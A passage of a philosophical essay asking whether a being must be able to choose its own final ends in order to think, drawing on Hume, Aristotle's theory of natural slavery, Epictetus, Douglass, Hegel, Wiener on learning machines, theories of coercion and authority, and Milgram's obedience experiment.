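# Whether a being must be able to choose its own purposes in order to think

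## The question, its terms, and what a constrained thinker can show

Some philosophers and scientists hold that nothing can think unless it can choose its own purposes. Immanuel Kant held something close to this about judgement, and the physicist David Deutsch has more recently argued for a version of it about computer programs. Others find the claim plainly false, and they can answer it with an example. Suppose a criminal forces an accountant to keep his books. She adds the columns correctly and notices when two digits have changed places, but the purpose of the work is his. By any ordinary standard she is thinking, so it seems that a person can think perfectly well while serving a purpose someone else chose.

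The example is good, but it proves less than it seems to. How much it proves depends on the exact claim, and "purpose", "choose" and "think" can each mean several things.

### Ends, means and minds

An end, or final end, is something a person aims at for its own sake. A means is something a person chooses because it serves an end. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) describes a plumber who repairs a dripping tap so that he can afford his children's college fees. The repair is a means, paying the fees is a further means, and the children's welfare is the end. The plumber is not thinking about his children while he works. Fehige points out that they are still dear to him, because that depends on how the thought of them would affect him if he had it.

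Autonomy of purpose is the ability to evaluate, choose and revise one's own final ends. Philosophers who write about personal autonomy usually mean more than this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes personal autonomy as including critical reflection on one's ends, finding out which commitments are authentically one's own, and living by them under pressure, which takes self-control, logical aptitude and a good memory. Kant and Jean-Paul Sartre had grander notions. Kant's was a will that gives itself its law independently of all appetite, and Sartre's was a complete freedom to choose one's own nature. Both thought that every human being has this freedom, while their critics doubt that anybody does. Neither position does much to distinguish a constrained thinker from an unconstrained one, which is a reason to use the more modest notion.

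Agency is the ability to bring things about because of one's aims and one's view of the situation. Rationality is fitting one's beliefs to the evidence and one's means to one's ends. Mentality is having any mental states, such as beliefs, desires, thoughts or experiences.

In ordinary life, a person can have some of these without the others. A woman lying half awake who hears rain on the roof and believes that it is raining has mental states, but she is not doing anything. A gambler who buys lottery tickets to clear his debts is acting, with an aim and a picture of his situation, but he is doing so irrationally. A man may decide after years of reflection to give up his career for painting, and then go about it so foolishly that he never finishes a canvas; he has autonomy of purpose but chooses his means badly. A two-year-old who drags a chair over to the biscuit shelf has found a good means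 to his end, although nobody would credit him with the ability to weigh and revise his final ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* describes a very young child's trust in her own judgement as "little more than the form of self-government".

Agency may not separate cleanly from autonomy. Philosophers who try to state the minimum requirements for self-governing agency tend to end up stating the requirements for agency itself. Suppose an addict tries to resist a craving, but it overrides her attempt and bypasses her decision altogether. She seems to lack autonomy, but it is also hard to see why her taking the drug is an action of hers. Someone who thinks that minds need autonomy could therefore argue that all agency involves some self-government. But this self-government is control over what one does, and a person could have plenty of it while still treating her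 final ends as fixed.

### Three versions of the thesis

The necessity thesis is the claim that nothing can have thoughts, or a mind, without autonomy of purpose. People who assert it may mean any of the following.

- On the exercise version, a thinker must actually set some of its own ends. A single thinker who sets none would refute it.
- On the capacity version, a thinker must be able to choose its ends, even if something prevents it from doing so. To refute this takes a thinker who is unable to choose, and it is not enough to find one who never does.
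- On the ownership version, which is weaker, a thinker must have ends that are its own, whether or not it chose them. An animal's hunger would qualify. Only a thinker with no ends of its own would refute it.

All of these versions are claims about every possible thinker, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute a version, and no number of free, self-directed thinkers would prove one. A thinker who is unable to choose ends does not set any, so whatever refutes the capacity version also refutes the exercise version. The reverse does not hold. This is easy to miss in argument, because defenders of the exercise version can respond to a difficult case by saying "but she could have chosen otherwise" without noticing that they have moved to the capacity version, which needs its own defence.

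### Ability and opportunity

The accountant's case refutes the narrow claim that nobody can think about a task unless its purpose is their own. Strictly speaking, it refutes none of the broader versions, because she has ends of her own, such as staying alive, and does the sums as a means to them. She has presumably set herself other ends over the years, too. The exercise version is about a thinker's ends as a whole, so only a thinker whose orders covered far more of life than bookkeeping could threaten it.

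A coerced human being is even weaker evidence against the capacity version. Coercion takes away the opportunity to choose but not the ability. A pianist without a piano still knows how to play, and the accountant can go back to deciding what her life is for once the criminal is under arrest. Even while she obeys, she exercises a kind of judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who forms an intention must treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow somebody's command. The criminal's threat works through that judgement, because she weighs it against the other things she cares about and decides to comply.

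Theorists of autonomy disagree about whether such a person is autonomous. Many require, besides inner capacities, what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as external enabling conditions: some social freedom, real options to choose from, and recognition by other people. Others hold that autonomy depends only on the inner capacities, whether or not circumstances let a person use them. If autonomy needs the outer conditions, the accountant has lost hers but goes on thinking, so the necessity thesis is false. A defender of the thesis will therefore prefer the inner reading, on which the accountant is still autonomous and her case is not a counterexample to the capacity version.

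A thinker who could not choose her ends even when unconfined and unobserved would be evidence against the thesis. Upbringing, injury, nature or design might conceivably produce such a thinker, but she would be hard to recognise, since a person who has never revised her ends may never have had cause to. The word "able" can also be read broadly. A newborn cannot evaluate ends today but probably will in twenty years, and a defender of the thesis might want to count that as being able. This reading makes the thesis harder to refute but less interesting, because it no longer ties thinking to anything the thinker can do at the time.

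None of this is about determinism. One might worry that nobody is ever able to choose ends, since earlier causes fix everything that anybody does. Incompatibilists, in the sense relevant to autonomy, do hold that an action is not autonomous if causes outside the agent determine it. Suppose they are right and determinism is true. Then the accountant lacks autonomy, and so do the criminal, his lawyer and everyone who ever agonised over a career. Determinism puts them all on the same side of the line, whereas the necessity thesis matters only if there is some difference between them. (It would also refute the thesis rather quickly, given that at least some of these people think.)

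### What the thesis is about

The thesis is also ambiguous about what requires autonomy of purpose. It could be any thought at all, reasoning, agency, or the standing of a person, meaning someone who is responsible for what she does and whom others must respect.

These claims differ a good deal in strength. Agents, reasoners and persons all have mental states, so if autonomy of purpose were necessary for having any mental states, it would be necessary for being any of these. But it could be necessary for being an agent, a reasoner or a person without being necessary for having mental states. Kant, for instance, made the capacity for autonomy the basis of the dignity of rational beings, and many philosophers have followed him in grounding respect for persons on it. They may well be right, but whether a dog believes there is food in its bowl would still be an open question, because an argument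 about who deserves respect has no premise about dogs' beliefs.

The same gap appears in human beings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common view that virtually everyone has the capacity for personal autonomy, except people with certain grave pathologies or handicaps. It would be a very large further step to say that these people have no thoughts, and the usual reasons for caring about autonomy don't support it. Similarly, if acting required a wide responsiveness to reasons, nonrational animals would seem never to act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious objection to the idea.

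### Reason as a servant

The best-known reason for rejecting the necessity thesis outright comes from *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reason does two things. It traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers causes and effects. Neither, he argued, moves anybody to act. In his example, a merchant wants the total of his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. The wish to pay comes from his passions, Hume's word for desires and emotions. The addition only shows him the amount, and it would be the same if the debt were somebody else's.

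Hume argued that reason cannot criticise the passions either. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, and only what can be true or false can conflict with reason. A passion such as anger, like a man's thirst or height, does not represent anything. We can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, but in both cases the mistake is in the judgement, not the passion. Hume therefore claimed that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is making no mistake of reason.

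Fehige calls the general view instrumentalism. It holds that the choice of means can be more or less rational, but the ends themselves cannot. He counts Bertrand Russell, Max Weber and John Rawls among those who have held it or something near it. Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions, put it more plainly than Hume. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), Simon describes reason as wholly instrumental. It "cannot tell us where to go" (quoted in Smus's notes on the book, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*) and can at most tell us how to get there.

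Simon's models of a reasoner fit the slogan. In the idealised model that economists use, the agent starts with a complete measure of how much she values each outcome and reasons from there. In Simon's more realistic model, bounded rationality, a mind needs a way to focus its attention, a way to generate alternatives, and the ability to gather facts and draw inferences from them. He does not include the ability to choose final ends. Elsewhere Simon defined behaviour as substantively rational when it suits "given goals" under given conditions, and observed that on this definition the actor's goals are the only thing about her that matters. So when the criminal supplies the accountant's goals, the correct entries are the same whoever makes them, and the accountant's contribution is to work them out.

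Many people find this picture of reason disturbing. In *Legal Reasoning After Post-Modern Critiques of Reason*, Suber (1997) writes that reason so understood "can work for any master", and he mentions thumbscrews and gas chambers among the things it can help to make. He compares it to modern logic, which checks whether a conclusion follows from the premises, not whether the premises are true. Kant insisted that reason must be able to judge ends as well. But the objection to a man who designs thumbscrews is moral, and it would be odd to support it by denying that he thought about the design.

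If instrumentalism is correct, nobody evaluates final ends by reasoning, yet people still reason, so the exercise and capacity versions are false. A defender might reply that we choose our final ends by some act other than reasoning, such as the kind of commitment Sartre had in mind. She would then have to explain why thinking should depend on an act that involves no thinking. The ownership version survives, and Hume lends it some support. He wrote that it could never concern us to learn what causes what if we were indifferent to both the causes and the effects. A creature with no passions would therefore have no motive to work anything out, though Hume's remark leaves open whether it could still have beliefs.

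Defenders of the stronger versions therefore have to reject instrumentalism, as some philosophers do. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing requires us to take the means to an end unless some norm also directs us in adopting ends. Hume himself may not have fully accepted instrumentalism. According to *Hume and instrumental reason* (1998), his arguments rule out all practical reason (reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what is the case), including instrumental reason. Even if they do, they don't rule out the merchant's arithmetic, which is a form of thinking.

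A more direct way to attack instrumentalism would be to find someone who revises a final end by reasoning. Fehige discusses a possible case from the philosopher Henry Richardson. A politician plans to help homeless people for show, to win votes. He thinks hard about what their lives are like, is appalled, and ends up wanting to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that deliberation has given the man a new final end. Fehige says that the man has discovered what his ends were all along, since a desire that vanished as soon as he looked properly at its object can hardly have been a desire for that object. It is not obvious what observation would settle this. Even if Richardson is right, the politician shows only that a human being can reason about final ends. The necessity thesis needs that, but it also needs the much stronger claim that a being who could not do what the politician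 did would have no thoughts at all.

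## Slaves, in Aristotle's theory and in fact

The accountant could choose her own ends again as soon as the criminal left her alone. Aristotle believed that a large part of humanity could never run their own lives. In the first book of the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, he argued that some people are slaves by nature, regardless of their city's laws, because their minds lack something a person needs to live well. If such people existed and could think, they would be a better test of the necessity thesis than anyone acting under a threat.

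The natural slaves Aristotle described, people who by nature lack the ability to deliberate, do not exist. His theory is still useful because he had to decide how much thinking a person could do without that ability, and on one good reading he decided it was a great deal. Real slaves are a weaker test than they first appear, because they had many purposes of their own.

### The natural slave

Aristotle defines the natural slave twice. The first definition only gives the meaning of the name: a human being who by nature belongs to someone else, as property that the owner uses in order to act. *Aristotle's Scientific Inquiry into Natural Slavery* (Karbowski 2013) compares this with how Aristotle thinks a scientific inquiry should begin, since an inquirer has to know what "centaur" would mean before he can ask whether there are any centaurs. Aristotle does not argue that natural slaves exist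 until the next chapter, where he describes their psychology. A natural slave can follow reason when someone else supplies it, but he does not have it himself. Other animals cannot even follow it, and obey their feelings. Some chapters later Aristotle adds that the slave has no deliberative part of the soul, the part that works out what to do, whereas a child has one that has not yet developed.

Aristotle did not infer that slaves have no thoughts. He disagreed with people who said that masters should give slaves only orders, and wrote that masters should admonish slaves even more than they admonish children. An adult slave can understand a reason, while a small child responds only to pleasure and pain.

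The classicist Heath (2008), in *Aristotle on natural slavery*, argues that Aristotle could not have meant that natural slaves are unable to reason for themselves about anything. That is the simplest reading, but it contradicts things Aristotle knew. He held that non-Greeks are generally natural slaves. He had also studied non-Greeks and written a book, now lost, about their customs. He credited the Egyptians with inventing mathematics and thought that they and the Babylonians were good astronomers. He must have known that the Persian king Xerxes had invaded Greece, which took a great deal of planning. Non-Greeks had to reason for themselves to do these things. So Aristotle's natural slaves must have theoretical reason, which finds out what is true, and technical reason, which works out how to make and arrange things.

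That leaves practical reason, which Aristotle distinguishes from technical skill in two ways. First, making something is worthwhile because of the product, whereas a good action is worth doing for itself. Second, technical skill is only knowledge of how to make something if one wants it. A shipbuilder also needs practical wisdom, which guides a life as a whole, to judge whether a ship is worth building. Herbert Simon, who thought reason is wholly instrumental, would say that technical reasoning is the only kind anybody has.

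### The Triballian craftsman

Aristotle stops short of saying that the natural slave cannot judge ends, which would make him a man without autonomy of purpose. Heath's example is the Triballians, a Balkan people whom the Greeks considered barbarous. According to Aristotle, they thought it *kalon* (fine or noble, and worth doing for its own sake) to sacrifice their fathers. They were appallingly wrong about what is fine, but they had the idea and acted on it, so by the standards of the necessity thesis they had final ends.

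Aristotle also locates the slave's defect in deliberation, which he does not think is about ends. A person's ends come from his character, and deliberation works back from an end to an action that would achieve it. This is true of free Greeks too. Heath points out that Aristotle wrote whole treatises arguing about how to live, so he cannot have considered arguments about ends pointless. But he held that people of good character do not need such arguments to find the right ends, and that people of bad character will not benefit from them. The natural slave is therefore not simply someone who cannot choose his ends. If autonomy of purpose means reasoning one's way to final ends, the masters in Aristotle's theory did not depend on it much either.

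Heath illustrates this puzzle with an imaginary Triballian craftsman. The man spends a day designing an unusual pot that Greek visitors might buy as a souvenir. That evening, he decides it is time he did something fine, and he thinks sacrificing his father would qualify. Why can he plan the pot but not the sacrifice, when both seem to require working out the steps that achieve a goal?

Heath answers that they differ in how much the planner has to take into account. Suppose a man sees someone who is hungry, thinks it would be a fine thing to help, and notices some food. The food belongs to somebody else, and stealing it would be disgraceful, so he should persuade the owner to donate it or find food that he has a right to give away. He still aims to help, but other things he cares about limit how he may do it. Such limits can come from any part of life, and Heath calls planning that takes them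 into account global deliberation. A craftsman also has to balance demands, such as strength against weight, but all of them concern the thing he is making. On Heath's reading, the natural slave can plan for one goal at a time but cannot fit his goals together into a life that goes well as a whole.

Aristotle complained that many free Greeks also lived without a settled plan. Heath thinks Aristotle's natural slave has a deeper problem. These free Greeks keep changing their minds about the good life, but they can deliberate in light of whatever view they currently hold. The slave has a view of what is worthwhile, but it doesn't control what he does. Heath compares this to his own difficulty with puzzles about rotated shapes. He understands the concepts and can see why an answer is right when someone shows it to him, but he cannot find it alone. He says he would be a natural slave if a worthwhile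 life depended on solving such puzzles. Heath calls the master "a kind of cognitive prosthesis" because, in Aristotle's theory, the master's guidance makes up for what the slave cannot do alone.

Someone who really was like this would have beliefs and final ends, and Heath says he might be extremely intelligent in every other respect. Aristotle mentions stewards, who were slaves, running a household so that its owner could devote himself to philosophy or politics. Such a man would not be a counterexample to the ownership version of the thesis, because his ends would come from his own character. Whether he would be a counterexample to the exercise version depends on whether people set the ends that their character gives them. If they don't, hardly any of Aristotle's free men set their own ends either.

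The capacity version is harder to judge. People often revise a final end because they notice it conflicts with something else they care about, and noticing such conflicts is part of global deliberation. A man who could never deliberate this way by himself might be unable to revise his ends by himself, so he would come close to being a counterexample.

But the natural slave is imaginary. Heath says in a note that he does not believe any human beings fit the account, and that Aristotle's theory would make Heath himself, as a Northern European, a natural slave. Aristotle attributed the defect to climate. He thought that cold made Europeans spirited but unintelligent, and that heat made Asians intelligent but lacking in spirit. The necessity thesis is about every possible thinker, so an imaginary thinker can count against it if he is possible. Aristotle's belief that natural slaves existed is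 very weak evidence that they are possible.

*Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* (Borçin 2024) argues that Aristotle's slave was less clever than this. It points out that Aristotle says the slave lacks the deliberative part "completely", and that technical reasoning is a form of deliberation. On this reading the slave can do simple means-end reasoning, such as choosing the right medicine for a patient or deciding how to cut leather for a shoe, and can support himself without a master, but he could never master a craft or invent mathematics. Borçin also denies that Aristotle regarded all or most non-Greeks as natural slaves, in which case the achievements of Egypt and Persia are not evidence about the slave's mind. The best evidence for this denial is Carthage. Heath allows for exceptions among non-Greeks, but Carthage is a whole city of them, since Aristotle ranked its constitution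 among the best he knew and also wrote that slaves could not form a city.

Borçin's objection seems to me a serious problem for Heath's method, but it matters less for this question than it does for scholars of Aristotle. Even on Borçin's reading, the slave understands reasons and picks means to ends, so he has thoughts. He does lose more of both his thinking and his self-direction than on Heath's reading, which might encourage a defender of the thesis. But Aristotle combined the two losses in his theory without having found them together in any actual person.

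### What slaves reported

Epictetus is an awkward case for anyone who believes in natural slaves. He was born a slave in Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, in the first century AD, and belonged to a secretary of the emperor Nero. Once freed, he taught Stoic philosophy, and his pupil Arrian wrote down his *Discourses*. His central term is *prohairesis*, Aristotle's word for the deliberated choice that natural slaves supposedly cannot make. Epictetus used it more broadly, for the faculty by which a person accepts or rejects how things appear to him and decides what to pursue. He held that no master can compel it. When someone threatens to chain him, he answers that they can chain his leg, but not even Zeus can overpower his choice.

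He also considered the objection that threats of death compel people all the time. He replied that a person who gives in has judged it better to comply than to die, so his own choice compels him, not the threat. The accountant complied in the same way. Epictetus went further and claimed that nobody could ever take away the faculty of choice. If he was right, no slave could be a counterexample to the capacity version, however harsh his bondage.

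The power to choose seems to depend on the body more than Epictetus allowed. Exhaustion and illness can damage a person's judgement directly, without presenting him with anything he could accept or reject. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, described this in his *Narrative* (1845). His owner had hired him out for a year to Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking slaves. After some months of field work and whippings, Douglass wrote, his intellect languished and he lost the wish to read. He spent Sundays, his only free time, in a stupor under a tree. He recovered, and after fighting Covey off one day he resolved that although he might remain a slave in form, he would never again be one in fact. Epictetus would have approved of that resolution.

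Douglass's best-known remark on the subject is that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one". In context, this does not support the necessity thesis, though on its own it might seem to imply that a slave who accepted his master's purposes could not be thinking. Douglass was writing about his time as a skilled caulker in the Baltimore shipyards, where he found his own jobs, made his own contracts and handed the wages to his master, Hugh Auld. This took plenty of thought, and Auld profited from it. But a master had to prevent thought about slavery itself, because the contented slave, Douglass wrote, must be able to detect no inconsistencies in it. Auld had understood this years earlier, when he stopped his wife from teaching the young Douglass to read, arguing that it would make him unfit to be a slave.

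Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel had proposed a different route from servitude to independence in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). In his story, two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as independent. One gives in rather than die and becomes the bondsman, and the other becomes his lord. Recognition from someone the lord treats as a mere thing is worth little to him, and he does nothing except enjoy what the bondsman produces. The bondsman has to hold his own desires in check and shape materials into something lasting. He sees his own activity in the finished object, and so acquires "a mind of his own" through work that seemed to belong entirely to someone else. Hegel adds that the bondsman must also have felt the fear of death shake everything he was attached to, since otherwise he gains only a kind of stubbornness.

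Hegel was not describing any actual plantation or household, so his story is not evidence about what most slaves went through. It also fits some kinds of work better than others. A man may recognise himself in a cabinet he has built, but pulling an oar all day leaves him nothing comparable to look at. The order of events in the story is more useful here, because the bondsman restrains himself and shapes things to the lord's wishes before he gains a mind of his own in Hegel's sense. It is hard to see how he could do those things without thinking.

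Hegel turned next to the Stoics, who claimed to be free whether on the throne or in chains. He thought their freedom was real but empty, because freedom in thought alone gives a person nothing in particular to do. An opponent of the capacity version could say something similar about a power of choice that never affects a being's life, although the being would still have that power.

### Wiener's clever slave

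Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and co-wrote a 1943 paper on purposeful machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he uses slavery to explain why he worries about machines that learn. He grants that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but says that it is also self-contradictory. The owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." His evidence is a guess that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters.

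Taken literally, Wiener's claim is about extremes, so it leaves room for a slave who is both very intelligent and very obedient. It is also unclear whether subservience means wanting what the master wants or being under the master's control. A Greek slave who understood his master's affairs far better than the master did would escape control even if he were devoted to his master, because the master could not check his advice. This is a good argument that intelligence threatens control. Intelligence threatens devotion only if it gives the slave new aims, and Wiener offers no argument that it does.

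Wiener's examples of machines are also about control. He describes a checkers program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of working and training. The program adjusted the weight it gave to various features of a position, often in ways that surprised people, but it kept playing to win. He also imagines a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. In pursuing exactly that aim, the factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt. Neither machine acquires a purpose of its own. When Wiener warns people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, he assumes that the machine will keep to it.

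He had been explicit about this some years before. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes a paper of 1952 in which Wiener said that the dangers of machines are not those of "an independent will and purpose" but come from human stupidity. Arthur Samuel was the engineer who wrote the checkers program. In September 1960, a few months after Wiener's article and in the same journal, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage. Whatever one thinks of that as a claim about machines, it points to a weakness in Wiener's comparison. The Greek philosopher had a will of his own before any Roman bought him, so his case cannot show that intelligence gave him one. (A servant whose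 makers had given it the wish to serve would be a different case again.)

### Two arguments from slavery

Two arguments that start from slavery are easily confused. The first is that slaves think while serving purposes imposed by others, so imposed purposes do not prevent thought. The second, suggested by Douglass and Wiener and in a different way by Hegel, is that thinking tends to give people purposes of their own, so a master who needs a thinking slave will have trouble keeping him.

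Both could be true, but the second is a claim about what thinking causes, not what thinking is. Running tends to make people thirsty, yet someone who ran all day without getting thirsty would still have been running. Likewise, if the causal claim is true, it would be surprising for a slave to think hard for forty years and never form a purpose of his own, but he would still have been thinking.

The causal claim is even in slight tension with the exercise version. If a person's thinking produces his first self-chosen purpose, then for a while he was thinking without having set any end. A defender could reply that he must have set some other end earlier, but the same problem then arises for that end.

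The behaviour of slaveholders is some evidence for the causal claim. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which they probably would not have done if they had expected literate slaves to serve just as contentedly. Douglass is an excellent witness but not a typical one, since a slave who was still resigned to his condition after learning to read was less likely to escape and write a book about it.

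It is also doubtful that reading gave Douglass a new final end. When he was about twelve, he got a school anthology that included a dialogue in which a slave argues his master into freeing him. He later wrote that such pieces put into words thoughts that had often flashed through his mind and died away because he could not express them. He already hated the prospect of being a slave for life, and reading helped him understand his situation and what he might do about it. On Hume's account, his thinking turned a desire he already had into arguments and plans, and much of that is instrumental reasoning.

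The first argument is sound, but it proves little more than the accountant's case did. A slave would refute the exercise version only if he had set himself no ends at all, and real slaves kept private ends of their own even when a master's orders covered nearly the whole day. As a boy, Douglass gave bread to poor white children in exchange for reading lessons. Later he held a secret Sunday school for some forty other slaves, who risked a whipping by attending. No master had ordered him to teach them, and his teaching served no master's purpose. He wrote that he did it because it delighted him to be doing something to better the condition of his race.

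Masters knew that slaves had ends of their own, and made use of this. The *Economics*, an ancient treatise on household management preserved among Aristotle's works, recommends that every slave have a definite end in view. In the passage that Borçin quotes, it advises masters to offer freedom as a prize, because slaves work willingly when there is a reward and a fixed term. Aristotle gives similar advice about freedom in the *Politics*, and in his will he asked his heirs to free the slaves who had looked after him when they reached the right age, if they deserved it. The advice and the will seem to conflict with his view that slavery benefited natural slaves. Heath suggests that a slave who hopes for freedom serves better and so, in Aristotle's eyes, contributes more to a worthwhile life while he serves. This explanation works only if the slave wants his freedom for reasons of his own.

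## People who act under threat or command

Threats depend on what a slave wants, just as promises of freedom do, since a whipping frightens only someone who wants to avoid it. Aristotle discusses similar pressure in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where a captain throws his cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody throws away his property for its own sake, Aristotle says, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew. He compares the captain with a man whom a tyrant orders to do something disgraceful while holding the man's parents or children hostage.

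Aristotle calls these acts mixed, but he thinks they are closer to voluntary than to involuntary. He judges an act by the person's aim at the time, and during the storm the captain wants the cargo gone. The cause that moves the captain's limbs is in him, so it is up to him whether to act. Aristotle contrasts him with a man who is carried off by a whirlwind, or by men he cannot resist, and contributes nothing to what happens.

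### What a threat needs in order to work

Suppose a robber points a gun at a clerk and tells her to open the safe. For the threat to work, she must believe him, predict what he will do if she refuses and if she complies, compare the two, and choose. The threat fails if she takes the gun for a toy, is sure he will shoot her anyway, or does not care whether she lives. If the safe had a fingerprint lock and he forced her thumb against it, she would not need to do any of this thinking and could even be unconscious.

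The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out Robert Nozick's influential 1969 definition, which reflects this difference. In somewhat simplified form, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and threatens to make her regret it. She finds the threat credible and refrains, partly to make the bad consequence less likely. An unconscious clerk does not raise the alarm either, but she has no reason for keeping quiet, so on Nozick's definition nobody has coerced her into silence.

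Some philosophers use "coercion" more widely. Michael Bayles and Grant Lamond count direct force as coercion, and Scott Anderson points out that force and threats are often part of a single activity. A prison, for example, holds people with both walls and penalties for escaping. On this wider usage, not all coercion presupposes a mind. The claim should therefore be limited to threats, on which there is old and wide agreement. Thomas Aquinas held that a man dragged along by force does not go willingly, but that fear of violence does not make an act involuntary. Thomas Hobbes even thought that agreements extorted by fear were valid. One can reject his view of contracts and still accept that frightened people act voluntarily.

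Threats also have the same structure as ordinary offers. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. The robber's proposal is a threat because it leaves his victim worse off than she would normally be, or than she ought to be. But the robber's victim and the company's customer have the same kind of reasoning to do. Anyone who says the clerk is not thinking when she opens the safe will have trouble explaining why the patient is thinking when he pays for the drug.

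Some responses to threats take little thought. A dog may drop a stolen sausage when its owner raises a hand. Aristotle accepted that some pressure is too strong for human nature to bear, and that we pardon people who give way to it. A clerk so terrified that her hands move before she has considered anything is somewhere between the captain and the man in the whirlwind. But most robbers need their victims to think at least enough to remember the combination to the safe, which a person in a blind panic will probably forget.

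Like the accountant's case, the clerk's is consistent with the ownership version of the necessity thesis. She has to care about something before the robber can threaten it, and a being with no ends of its own could be moved by force but not intimidated. The case is harder to reconcile with the stronger versions. The clerk's reasoning requires her to prefer her life to her employer's money, but it doesn't require her to be able to revise that preference. If she could decide on the spot that survival no longer mattered to her, the robber's threat would be much less reliable. This doesn't prove that a thinker with wholly fixed ends is possible, since the clerk presumably isn't one, but such a thinker would be able to do the reasoning that a threat calls for.

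### Deciding to obey

The accountant had to rely on her own judgement even in deciding to obey, and so does the clerk. Sarah Buss makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy. Her argument starts from the idea that to act is to initiate an action, which nobody else can do for me. The robber can give the clerk a powerful reason to open the safe, but only she can form the intention to open it. If she concluded that she should obey but gave that conclusion no authority over what she did, it would not really be her conclusion about what to do, and whatever moved her hands would not be her own power to act.

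Buss describes a related argument from philosophers who follow Kant. In their view, when people make up their minds, a fact alone doesn't determine how much it should count. So the clerk still has to treat the gun as a reason, even if this takes her no time.

Buss says that authority over one's own actions is only the form of self-government. A president can sign every law while the army decides what the laws will be. In the same way, a person can authorise her own actions without having much power over the motives behind them. Brainwashing, depression and even tiredness can put her in that position. Buss's argument therefore implies that an obedient person judges what to do, which is enough for thought, but not that she can choose her final ends.

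Robert Paul Wolff thought that a person could still lose his autonomy by obeying. *In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff, 1970) distinguishes power, the ability to compel people, from authority, the right to command them. A thief with a gun has power over the man whose wallet he takes, but no authority. Obedience in Wolff's strict sense means doing what someone says *because* he says it. The autonomous man may do what another person tells him, "but not because he has been told to do it."

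By this standard the clerk keeps her autonomy, since she opens the safe because of the gun and would ignore the same words from an unarmed man. Wolff worries about the loyal official who would open it for anyone with the right form. Such a man can decide to follow orders without trying to find out whether they are good, and Wolff says that he forfeits his autonomy by doing so. Wolff thought this was very common, and he writes later in *In Defense of Anarchism* that most people "accept unthinkingly" their rulers' claims to authority.

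Wolff's own comparison makes it fairly clear that "unthinkingly" here means "without questioning". He says a responsible man learns about his duties from others as a mathematician learns from other mathematicians, by following their arguments and seeing that they are valid. He does not learn as people learn from an explorer, by accepting reports of things they cannot see for themselves. But people who believe an explorer's account of a distant river do have thoughts about the river, even though they haven't checked them. Wolff also holds that nobody can give up responsibility for his actions, because it comes with the capacity for choice, and that a man can only refuse to acknowledge it. The obedient official therefore still has the capacity he is failing to use, so he is not a counterexample to the capacity version.

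Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought it could be rational to do something because one has been told to. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Suppose a walker hires a mountain guide and they get lost in fog. The guide says to go left, but she has a hunch that the path is on the right. On Raz's account, the guide's instruction should replace her own weighing of the question, because if she treats it as just one more consideration to set against her hunch, she will tend to make the mistakes she hired him to avoid.

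Raz had already argued, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), that there can be good reasons not to act on one's own assessment. In one of his examples, a woman called Ann has to decide on an investment the same evening, after an exhausting day. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgement about it, not because she has concluded that it is a bad investment. It would be strange to call this a failure to think.

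Wolff would not necessarily object to the walker. He imagines a sinking ship whose captain is giving orders about the lifeboats, and says he might well follow them because confusion would be dangerous. He denies that this would be obedience, because he would have decided for himself that compliance was best. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call such a decision, and partly about whether a person has a duty to work out for himself what he ought to do, as Wolff believed, or whether it is more important that he does what he has reason to do. In later work Raz accepted that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Plausible examples are whom to marry and many choices of final ends, and Raz was not recommending that anyone let someone else make those choices.

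Both philosophers describe people who have at least considered whether to comply, but plenty of obedience looks less reflective. Wolff says that we become conditioned to respond to printed forms and badges, and that the mere sight of a uniform is often enough to make us obey. How much goes on in the mind of someone who obeys this way is partly an empirical question.

### Milgram's experiment

In 1963 the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram published the most famous experiment on obedience. He recruited forty men and told them they were helping with a study of memory and punishment. Each participant read word pairs to a "learner" in another room, tested him on them, and pressed a switch that supposedly shocked him for each wrong answer. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an accountant working for Milgram, and he received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall,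 and soon afterwards he stopped answering. Whenever a participant hesitated, an experimenter in a grey coat replied with one of four set phrases, which ranged from "Please continue" to a statement that he had no other choice. Twenty-six of the forty continued to 450 volts.

Nobody threatened these men, and they knew they could keep their payment whatever happened, so they were not coerced in the way the clerk is. They had to read the list correctly, judge each answer and keep track of the voltage, so they were not acting mechanically either. Milgram reported that many of them sweated, trembled and stuttered, and that fourteen had fits of nervous laughter. Such distress would be hard to explain if they had no thoughts about what they were doing.

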